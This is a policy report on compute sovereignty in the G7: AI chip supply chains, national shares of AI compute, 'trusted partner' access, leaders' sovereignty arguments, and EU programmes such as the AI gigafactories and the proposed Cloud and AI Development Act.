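# Compute sovereignty and trusted-partner access to AI chips, data centres and models in the G7

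## What compute is, who supplies it and where the G7 states stand

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute sovereignty is the idea that a state should control enough of that capacity to avoid depending on a foreign government or company. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. Compute sovereignty has become an issue in the group because its members hold such unequal amounts of compute. Roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American firms design most of the chips and run most of the large clouds. The other six members can build their own capacity, rent it, or accept American supply on American conditions as "trusted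 partners", meaning allies that the US government has vetted.

### Why AI needs large clusters of chips

An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia. Analysts compare AI chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, released in 2022, that would do the same work. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives the H100's release price as $34,000 and reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

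Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes thousands of these chips working as one machine. A model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts gradually as the chips process the training data. Each chip does a share of the calculation, then exchanges results with the others before the next round can begin, so one slow connection holds up the whole cluster. Developers therefore pack the chips closely together and connect them with very fast links. An estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by December 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

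Running a finished model, called inference, places different demands on hardware than training does. The model's numbers no longer change, and each user's request is a separate job for one server or a small group of them, so an operator can spread copies of the model over many sites. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move and inference as moderately portable, since inference must still run fairly near users to answer quickly. A country with a few mid-sized data centres cannot train a frontier model, but it can run one if the developer provides a copy.

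### The supply chain, step by step

American companies design most AI chips, and the one large exception is China's Huawei. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and for over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest, while Huawei had roughly 6 percent of chips in 2025. Chip designers use specialised software, chiefly from two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, listed this software as a chokepoint in an older overview of the industry.

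Chip factories print patterns with light, and for the finest features they need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which cost more than $150 million each, according to MacroPolo. ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese firms are strong in other chip-making equipment and materials. So although Germany and Japan have little compute of their own, they have something the United States needs. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, counts both among the states that control key chokepoints, along with the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

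Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The United States therefore depends on a foreign supplier too.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised type that is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. TSMC then joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China lead the wider packaging industry. Supply has been tightest for memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent, by value, of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced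 logic. A European newcomer with a good chip design would probably have more trouble getting memory and packaging than getting time on TSMC's production lines.

Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble many of the finished chips into servers. The servers go into data centres, most of which belong to a handful of American companies. The largest of these companies are the hyperscalers, firms that run cloud data centres worldwide, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

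Electricity is the input to compute that a state mostly has to source at home. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, roughly New York State's peak demand. The price of power matters less than how soon the grid can deliver it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that a year's delay would cost an American site about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost it $441 million. They estimate that a project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 in Germany. They call their assumptions contestable, and the timelines leave out early land permitting, so the order of countries is more reliable than the exact number of months.

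Cloud software sits on top of the hardware. It rents out the chips, schedules jobs and controls who can log in. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead again here. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis which found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. The last step is the model. The leading developers outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and the best-known European developer is Mistral in France.

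### How much compute each G7 state has

The most recent figures come from customs records, which can show where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used such records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has been growing and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

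The figures for the other six members are less precise and give only upper limits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the whole EU, which includes France, Germany, Italy and 24 other countries, at less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025. A chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), leaves 5 percent for all countries outside the United States, China and the EU, a group that includes the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada as well as the Gulf states, India and South Korea.

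| State | Share of world AI compute on its soil | Measure and date | Source for the share | Months from approval to running chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent | Customs data, since 2022 | Epoch AI | 24 |
| France | Part of the EU's total of under 5 percent | High-performance AI compute, 2025 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Roughly 24 to 36 |
| Germany | Part of the same EU total | As for France | Phillips-Robins and colleagues | 42 |
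| Italy | Part of the same EU total; no major AI site publicly known to be running | As for France | Phillips-Robins and colleagues | No estimate |
| United Kingdom | Part of the 5 percent outside the US, China and the EU | Frontier AI compute, 2025–26 estimate | MUFG | 34 |
| Japan | Part of the same 5 percent | As for the UK | MUFG | No estimate |
| Canada | Part of the same 5 percent | As for the UK | MUFG | Roughly 24 to 36 |

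Those ceilings are less firm than they look, because the sources imply different shares for the world outside the United States and China. The share is 18 percent in the customs data and about 10 percent in the MUFG chart. An earlier version of *Compute Forecast*, by the forecasting project Europe 2031, cites an assumption by the AI Futures Project of only 2 percent for 2026. If 18 percent is right, one or two of the six could well hold more than the chart allows.

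The methods fail in different ways. Customs records follow chips to the country that declares them, which may not be their final destination. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Counts of data centres depend on what owners make public, so the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. If China has more compute than the count shows, every other country's share is smaller. Coverage is also thin overall. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60-odd largest sites, including some still under construction, equal only about 27 percent of deployed AI compute.

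Epoch AI's count of GPU clusters is also old. It dates from May 2025, when it gave the United States three-quarters of the total and described Germany, Japan and France as marginal. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so the world has probably added more capacity since the count than existed at the time. Each of the other six G7 states probably still has a low single-digit share, but these sources are not reliable enough to rank the six.

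Rankings of countries by compute can mislead badly. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a list by the vendor TRG Datacenters, appears to rank countries by announced capacity. It gives France the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s, the United Kingdom 120,000 and Germany 51,000, and puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million. In Epoch AI's database, four planned French sites alone total about 2.4 million, and a single planned campus in Abu Dhabi accounts for 20 million, though that figure is a very rough guess based on the campus's stated power supply.

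Announcements do at least show the general trend. The current version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI data centres will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries, to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with France holding 37 percent of the total and Germany 9 percent. The forecast assumes that developers complete most of what they have announced.

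### Location, ownership and use

All of these shares are based on where the chips are located. Measured by ownership, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This figure is close to the American share by location, but the two measures differ because a Microsoft data centre in Germany, for example, counts towards Germany's total by location and America's by ownership.

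Users form another group. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many clusters are available remotely through cloud services, so a researcher in Milan may be using chips in Virginia. Owners also rent to one another. According to Epoch AI's database, Oracle is expected to lease the Abilene cluster and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Funding, chips and use can also be split within one project. A planned one-gigawatt campus in France is to be funded with money from France and the United Arab Emirates and will probably use Nvidia chips, and the database names Mistral as the user.

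Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, apply the same distinction to the whole supply chain, recording separately what a country's firms supply and what happens on its territory. Swiss firms supply nine of the 137 elements tracked, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese firms supply one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a site proves that the government controls anything, a caution that also applies to national compute tables.

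### Compute sovereignty and "trusted partner"

In this report, compute sovereignty is a state's ability to decide who uses compute, for what and under whose law, without another state's permission. It comes in degrees, and a state can have it at one layer, such as the building, but lose it at another, such as the cloud software. Data sovereignty concerns whose law governs data. Storing data at home does not guarantee data sovereignty, because a foreign firm may still manage the data. A national AI model is one that a domestic developer has trained, even if it runs entirely on rented foreign chips.

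Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the relation between these things into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and fit with local norms (N), and define sovereignty as the weighted sum

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

where the weights add up to 1 and reflect a government's priorities. Control over models has its own equation,

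M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, with a ceiling of 1.

Here x is spending on models, a is how much capacity each unit of spending buys, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. If a country has plenty of data but no compute, the product D·C is zero and only the term for direct spending on models remains. The formula is useful for showing this interaction, but it is weak at showing whether a country needs another state's permission to obtain chips. Spending raises the compute score C regardless of who made the chips, and foreign dependence enters only through a separate penalty for openness. A government could score well on C and still need an export licence (a supplier state's permission to send goods abroad) for its next shipment of chips.

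Officials and analysts use "trusted partner" in three senses. The first concerns access to chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, sorted countries into tiers with different limits on chip purchases. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* names India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates among the economies the framework would have hurt. The second concerns access to models, where a government lets vetted foreign states or companies use frontier models that it withholds from others. The third is membership of a supply-chain group, whose states coordinate on minerals, chip-making or investment. A country that is trusted in one sense is not necessarily trusted in the others. For example, it may belong to a supply-chain group and buy all the chips it can afford, but still be unable to use the newest American model.

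There are four competing positions on what the other G7 states should do. Supporters of national control want enough compute at home, under domestic law and domestic operators, that no foreign government can switch it off. Those who would rent from the cheapest supplier regard compute as a traded service like any other and doubt that national programmes are worth the money. The World Bank economist Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, finds that production costs differ by only 12–20 percent across 85 countries, which limits both what a renter can save by shopping around and the extra cost of building at home. American supporters of conditional access believe Washington should supply allies on terms that keep chips secure and out of rivals' hands, and the think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the 2026 chip shortage has given the United States more leverage to do so. Advocates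 of an allied bloc, including Phillips-Robins and colleagues, reply that building AI infrastructure for the whole world is too big a job for any one democracy, the United States included, and that the allies should pool their energy, capital and supply-chain strengths.

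## The case for national control of compute

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, launched a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, he argued that Canada relies heavily on foreign suppliers for compute, cloud services and data storage, and lacks the leverage to push back. He warned that AI "could be weaponised against us", as payment systems and supply chains could be, and promised that Canadians would be "masters in our own house". Eight days later the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, and the company shut both models down worldwide. Carney said that weekend that "it is never a good idea to have one option", Gillies and Ma (2026) reported in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*.

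### Who holds which version

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a Berlin summit in November 2025 that Europe must not become a "vassal" of foreign technology companies, and called for a "European preference" to strengthen its own companies (Daily Sabah, *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants*, 2025).

German chancellor Friedrich Merz also thinks his country depends far too much on American software and wants Europe to have its own data centres, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US* (2025). His aim is narrower than Macron's. The German government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* rules out "digital self-sufficiency" as a goal and proposes that the state become an "anchor customer", a large and dependable buyer whose orders help European suppliers grow.

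Britain's case for national control is about influence. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) rejected any attempt to "go it alone". She wants Britain to reduce its "over dependencies" and become an "indispensable partner" to other countries.

In 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". In September 2026 she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift. Von der Leyen still wants more computing capacity in Europe.

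Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that no other G7 member wants to depend on the United States. His evidence for Italy and Japan is indirect. Italy signed the Volta Declaration, which he lists among moves towards technological independence, and AI companies from both countries joined the leaders' session at the G7 summit in Evian.

Independent advocates are less patient than the politicians. The day after the June order, Chattopadhyay (2026) wrote in *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban* that AI sovereignty was no longer a "tomorrow problem". Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU now takes the subject seriously but has not effectively reduced its dependencies.

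### Four arguments for control at home

The continuity argument is that hospitals, utilities and public offices will come to rely on AI, and that a foreign government could then stop essential services by giving orders to its own companies. A state therefore needs compute that no foreign government can switch off. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law, already describes cloud and AI as "indispensable pillars" of the economy and society. Canada has pledged to treat AI as critical infrastructure on a par with energy and defence, according to *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026). Most of this reliance is still to come. Carney said that only 12 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI.

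The June order showed that Washington can cut off a service. The claim that domestic compute would have kept it running is harder to defend. The order withdrew models, so even a country with many data centres of its own would have needed another model to run. Hardware is another weakness, since even vast European computing centres would run on foreign chips, as Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* notes. Chips already installed should keep working for some time, so domestic compute offers better protection against a cut-off of weeks than one of years.

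Jurisdiction is a separate concern, because a service can run without interruption while a foreign authority reads the data. Supporters argue that some health, government and defence data should be under home law alone. An American provider remains subject to American law even when its servers are in Frankfurt, so they conclude that the state needs a provider of its own. They usually cite the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. French Tech Journal reports that French regulators blocked a flagship health-data project for years over this risk, because it used American cloud providers.

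This argument assumes that ownership determines who can access the data. American cloud companies dispute this, saying they can keep European data in Europe and encrypt it. Encryption protects stored data well, but most AI systems must decrypt data to process it. When PoliticsHome asked an interviewee whether American companies could act independently of their government, the interviewee replied, "It's not clear." That doubt may be tolerable for routine records, but it probably is not for military planning.

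The industry argument is that AI will create a great deal of wealth, and that firms, skilled workers and tax revenue will gather where the compute is, so a country that rents from abroad will lose all three. In *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*, three German officials, Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus (2026), expect digital sovereignty to be decisive for where value is created. The Government of Canada complains in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that small companies send money offshore when they rent foreign clouds, and that nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters abroad.

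However, firms probably do not base themselves where the compute is. According to Canada's own strategy, companies move south to find customers and capital, and a supercomputer in Ontario would supply neither. Kendall's best-known figure is that 5 percent of a trillion-dollar AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. This supports backing chip design but has little bearing on where to put data centres, because a British chip designer could earn that money from chips installed in Texas. A more modest version of the argument holds up better. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not need to win the race to build the largest models, but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying AI.

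The last argument is that having some capacity of its own gives a state bargaining power, because it can refuse bad terms and so obtain better ones. Suppliers and their governments can exploit a customer that has no alternative. Merz (2026) told his party's conference in February that countries that fall behind in semiconductors or AI lose political influence as well as economic strength.

A state with one or two percent of the world's compute could keep a few vital services running during a dispute, but the US government would know that the state's companies still needed American clouds. Buying more Nvidia chips also gives the buyer nothing that the United States needs. Kendall's version partly avoids this difficulty, because she wants Britain to supply things that others lack, such as chip designs and the testing of advanced models by its AI Security Institute. ASML's lithography machines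 and Zeiss's mirrors already give the Netherlands and Germany such leverage. If the aim is bargaining power, spending on such specialities may achieve more than another data centre. A credible plan to build national capacity can still help before it produces any compute, since harsh American terms would push allies towards other suppliers.

### Three degrees of ambition

Leaders use the word "sovereignty" for goals that differ enormously in cost. The most demanding is self-sufficiency along the whole chain, from chip-making machines to models. Kendall says that some countries want this, but the British and German governments reject it for themselves, and the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) states that sovereignty "does not mean isolation or protectionism". Self-sufficiency also looks unachievable. *AI: Europe Doomed to Manage Its Dependence* (Szczepanski, 2026)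 reports that the French think tank Digital New Deal examined 25 national strategies and found most countries "structurally dependent" on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models. Even the United States relies on Taiwan for its chips.

A smaller goal is a protected minimum, where the state ensures that it and the most critical services always have some capacity under home control and leaves the rest to the market. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie*, Merz (2026) described German policy on microelectronics in May as minimum capacities in critical areas, together with reliable partnerships. Canada's plan for data centres is similar. The government cites an estimate that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 and expects the hyperscalers to supply much of it. The partnerships it is negotiating for sovereign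 capacity would provide 850 megawatts, about 15 percent of that need.

The least demanding goal is the ability to switch suppliers. France and Germany's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) asks for systems that let a user change provider "within reasonable time and financial expenditure". To make this possible, the two governments recommend modular design, open data standards, contracts with several vendors and exit plans. Carney's remark about having only one option concerns the same goal, but his strategy goes further. Canada is to build at home first, work with allies where it cannot, and buy from abroad only as a last resort.

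The difference is easiest to see in a national health service that uses AI to warn of deteriorating patients, read scans and write up consultations. Canada already does some of this. Its strategy cites a study in which unexpected deaths on a hospital ward fell by 26 percent after staff began using CHARTWatch, an early-warning system. In Alberta, hundreds of emergency doctors use an AI tool called Jenkins to write their notes.

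| Degree of ambition | What the health service would need | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Home-made chips, memory and chip-making machines, plus home-built data centres, cloud software and models | A failure at home, with no foreign supplier to fall back on |
| Protected minimum | A list of tasks that must not stop, a home-controlled data centre with spare chips, and stored models that hospitals may run without the developer's permission | A long halt in deliveries of foreign chips and parts |
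| Ability to switch | Records in open formats, software that runs on several clouds, a second set of models already tested on patients' data, and capacity reserved with another supplier | An order that covers both suppliers, for example because both are American |

A health ministry would first have to decide which tasks are critical. Doctors can manage without AI note-taking for a month, but a ward that has cut its night staff because software monitors the patients cannot easily do without that software. Such an early-warning system probably needs little compute, so protecting it would be cheap, while protecting every AI tool in every hospital would cost far more. Planning to switch providers looks cheaper still, but if a large provider shuts down, all its customers will look for a replacement in the same week, and a hospital without reserved capacity may find none.

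The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set graded requirements for public purchasing. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels of assurance. Level 1 requires only that the infrastructure be in the EU, level 2 adds proven independence from other countries, level 3 requires European ownership, control and staff, and level 4 demands full control of the supply chain. A hospital's appointment system might need level 1 and its patient records level 3. Level 4 is meant for the most critical uses, including defence. It comes close to requiring self-sufficiency, and it is hard to see how a data centre full of Nvidia chips could meet it.

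### Sovereignty as a product

Some critics distrust the language of AI sovereignty because the companies that states want to depend on less are among its keenest promoters. Yew, Creasey and colleagues studied Nvidia's blog posts on "sovereign" AI from 2019 to 2025, along with marketing material from the large cloud companies and model developers, in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells audiences that "every country needs sovereign AI", and the company works with more than ten governments on such projects. It lobbied Japan's government to generate more electricity for AI. Amazon and Microsoft both offer a "sovereign" cloud for the EU. France's digital minister called such offers "sovereignty-washing" in 2025.

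Huang also pressed the point in person at a dinner in the Élysée Palace in June 2025, where he told his French hosts that they were "too slow", according to The Star's *Europe fights for AI independence to avoid becoming tech 'colony'* (2025). The dinner marked a deal between Nvidia and Mistral to build data centres. Macron called the resulting cloud platform "our fight for sovereignty", Computer Weekly reported, although it runs on Nvidia's processors.

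Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave Western companies exclusive rights to produce oil in Middle Eastern countries. The companies spoke of partnership and national progress, and some took local names, but they kept control of operations. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas to contain disputes over profits. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal ownership, but many still could not inspect the companies' operations. Training did not solve the problem either, because it mostly taught local workers to operate the companies' equipment.

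The parallel is closest where customers learn one supplier's tools and then cannot easily leave. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a commercial service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that rate, licences for a national cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost $45 million a year. Moving to another firm's chips would mean retraining staff and rewriting software.

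Yew and colleagues accept that the comparison has limits. Oil companies came to buy what the host country had, whereas AI companies come to sell, which leaves today's buyers weaker in one respect. A government that nationalised an oilfield gained a resource that foreigners needed, but one that seized a data centre would own machines that age quickly and that only foreign suppliers can replace.

Advocates of national control reply that misuse of a label is a reason to define it properly. The Franco-German paper proposes tests that a provider cannot pass through marketing alone. The provider's top holding company should have its headquarters in an EU state, and the provider should disclose who owns it and its subcontractors, and how far it depends on other countries economically, legally and technically. A European cloud region owned by a company based in Seattle would fail the headquarters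 test, and Mistral would have to disclose its platform's reliance on Nvidia.

On paper, this answers much of the criticism, but the tests are not binding, and a provider can offset weakness in one area with strength in another. Under certain conditions, a provider may also have its headquarters in a "trusted international partner state", which here means a supplier country that Europeans trust, the reverse of the usual American sense. The proposed EU law would be binding, but it uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times without defining either, according to Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*. Its four levels could serve as a definition if officials apply them strictly. If the EU counts the United States as a trusted partner for most purposes, American vendors will be able to go on selling services to Europe as "sovereign" much as they do now.

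## What the G7 governments have funded and built

On 30 July 2026 the EU offered €10 billion of public money towards seven very large AI data centres. Only about €1 billion of it was committed by then, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Canada's funding is also smaller than its headline figure suggests, and the biggest French project depends on a Japanese investor. Governments publish their budgets far more readily than their payments, so readers can usually find out how much they have promised but rarely how much they have spent.

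### The EU's AI factories

The EU's public compute consists mainly of supercomputers that the EU and participating states buy together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It has deployed 12 so far, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Two, JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, are exascale machines, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. EuroHPC JU is also setting up 19 "AI factories", which combine computing time with free technical help for start-ups and small companies. Thirteen "antennas" connect users in other countries to these factories.

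A start-up normally gets time on these machines by answering an access call, an open invitation to apply. It states what it wants to do, which machine it needs and how many chip-hours it wants (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). When the calls for industry opened in 2025, newcomers could ask for up to 5,000 chip-hours and more experienced firms for up to 50,000. Requests of these sizes needed little more than a technical check, while outside experts judged larger ones on merit. The EuroHPC JU awards the hours, and the centre that hosts the machine opens an account. Start-ups and small firms pay nothing for innovation work.

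Fifty thousand chip-hours would run about 70 chips for a month, or the 100,000 chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for half an hour. The access calls therefore suit a company that wants to adapt an existing model to, say, medical scans, but they offer far too little computing time to train a frontier model.

### The gigafactories

AI gigafactories are meant to close that gap. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each one to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the minimum is 100,000 chips per site and that the seven sites together would more than double the existing network's capacity.

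The EU will leave building and running the gigafactories to consortia of companies, investors and public bodies. Consortia bid to build them, and the EU and member states then sign contracts to buy computing time from the winners. That guaranteed income should help the consortia borrow and attract investors. The Commission hopes that its €10 billion will attract another €20 billion of private money. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission estimate that each site needs at least €4–5 billion, so seven would need roughly €28–35 billion. The combined €30 billion would be about enough for seven sites if the private money arrives.

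National governments must also promise money. If a state pledges funds for a gigafactory on its territory and the evaluators choose none there, the pledge lapses, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. The state may then choose to support a site elsewhere. Once the sites open, the EU and the paying states will make their computing time available to users who live or work in participating countries. These users include start-ups, established industry, universities and public authorities, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

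The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI. At the time, it wanted €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. An informal call drew 77 proposals, with possible sites in Germany, Italy, France and seven other countries, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The EuroHPC JU planned to open the formal call in February 2026 "or later", but opened it at the end of July.

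Bids were originally due on 12 November, but Lot 2 of the call closed on 3 December. The EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 because some member states had not finished their budget procedures. It also told bidders to resubmit everything already in its system, for technical reasons. The official plan is still to choose the winning projects in early 2027 and have them running within 18 months, which means the second half of 2028 if there are no more delays.

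Most of the public money is due to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. A consortium would therefore have to order chips and begin construction in 2027, before most of that money is available. This may be why a bid needs partners with income from other business. One group bidding for a Nordic-Baltic site consists of Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage manufacturer Skeleton (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

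The chips will be largely American. Following the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. Consortia may also buy from other suppliers in Europe or "likeminded countries" and reserve part of their spending for European start-ups.

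Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000 chips in total, about 3.5 percent of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. The world total will be much higher by 2028. Each gigafactory would have about as many chips as Abilene was running in December 2025, though newer ones. Together they would greatly increase Europe's public compute but would barely change its share of world compute.

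### The Cloud and AI Development Act

While the gigafactories add supply, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would direct public demand towards providers that meet sovereignty tests. Newman (2026), in *Google, Amazon, Microsoft face further delay*, reported another postponement in May, and the Commission published the text on 3 June 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve it, and that process was still under way in mid-November. Several European stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

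The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Under its plan, each member state would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". Officials would do the environmental and planning work in advance and issue a baseline permit for the whole zone. A developer would then need only the permits specific to its installation, and the authorities would have to decide on those within 12 months. Faster permits would help in Germany, where projects take much longer than in the United States, but grid connections could still delay projects there.

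The most contested part of the Act would require cloud companies that sell to the public sector to qualify at one of four levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the tests for each level, which include the requirements of the levels below it. European cloud providers' market share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70 percent.

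- **Level 1:** The provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there. Foreign-owned providers must also show that their home country does not make them report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them.
- **Level 2:** Staff must work in the EU as well. A foreign-owned provider must prove that neither its owner nor a foreign government can read the data, interrupt the service or impose sanctions through it. It must list all its software components and have a plan for replacing foreign ones.
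- **Level 3:** Staff must be EU citizens, and no foreign state or company may control the provider. The Commission can make exceptions for approved countries.
- **Level 4:** There are no exceptions for approved countries, and the provider must control all its software, with no foreign body steering the development of any component, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

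These tests do not cover hardware, so Großwald's summary of level 4 as full control of the supply chain is too broad, and Nvidia chips would not in themselves disqualify a data centre. However, the chips depend on drivers and other software tools whose development Nvidia controls, and a data centre using them would fail level 4 if officials read it strictly. Under a looser reading, the same data centre could earn the highest grade of European sovereignty while needing American approval to replace any of its processors.

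The exception at level 3 matters most to American companies. To approve a country, the Commission must find that the country's government cannot compel a provider to disrupt or degrade a service, and does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The country must also keep its market open to European cloud companies. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, the United States seems unlikely to pass the first two tests.

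A cloud company applies to the authority in the member state where it has its head office. For level 1 it assesses itself, but for levels 2 to 4 it needs an independent audit every year. The authority has 60 days to examine the evidence, and other member states then have 60 days to object. If the national authorities cannot settle a dispute, the Commission does.

Governments would have a year from the Act's entry into force to decide which of their activities need more than level 1. An activity would need more if it contributes to "the preservation of public order" in fields such as health, energy, justice or defence. All other public bodies would need only level 1. An authority that has to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so. If Parliament and the Council agreed in 2027, the last authorities would probably switch in 2029.

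A public body may still buy an unrecognised service if no suitable recognised one exists, if a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bid, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. When buying innovative cloud services and AI systems, public bodies would also have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to the European industry, but this would count for at most 15 points out of 120, which a cheaper or better American bid could easily make up.

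Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) concludes that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers, and it criticises the public-order threshold in particular. The criticism seems fair for ordinary administration, where an American company could qualify at level 1 with European servers. Levels 3 and 4 could change the market for police, military and some hospital systems, but only if governments assign many activities to them, and a finance ministry facing a large migration bill will have reasons to choose level 2 instead.

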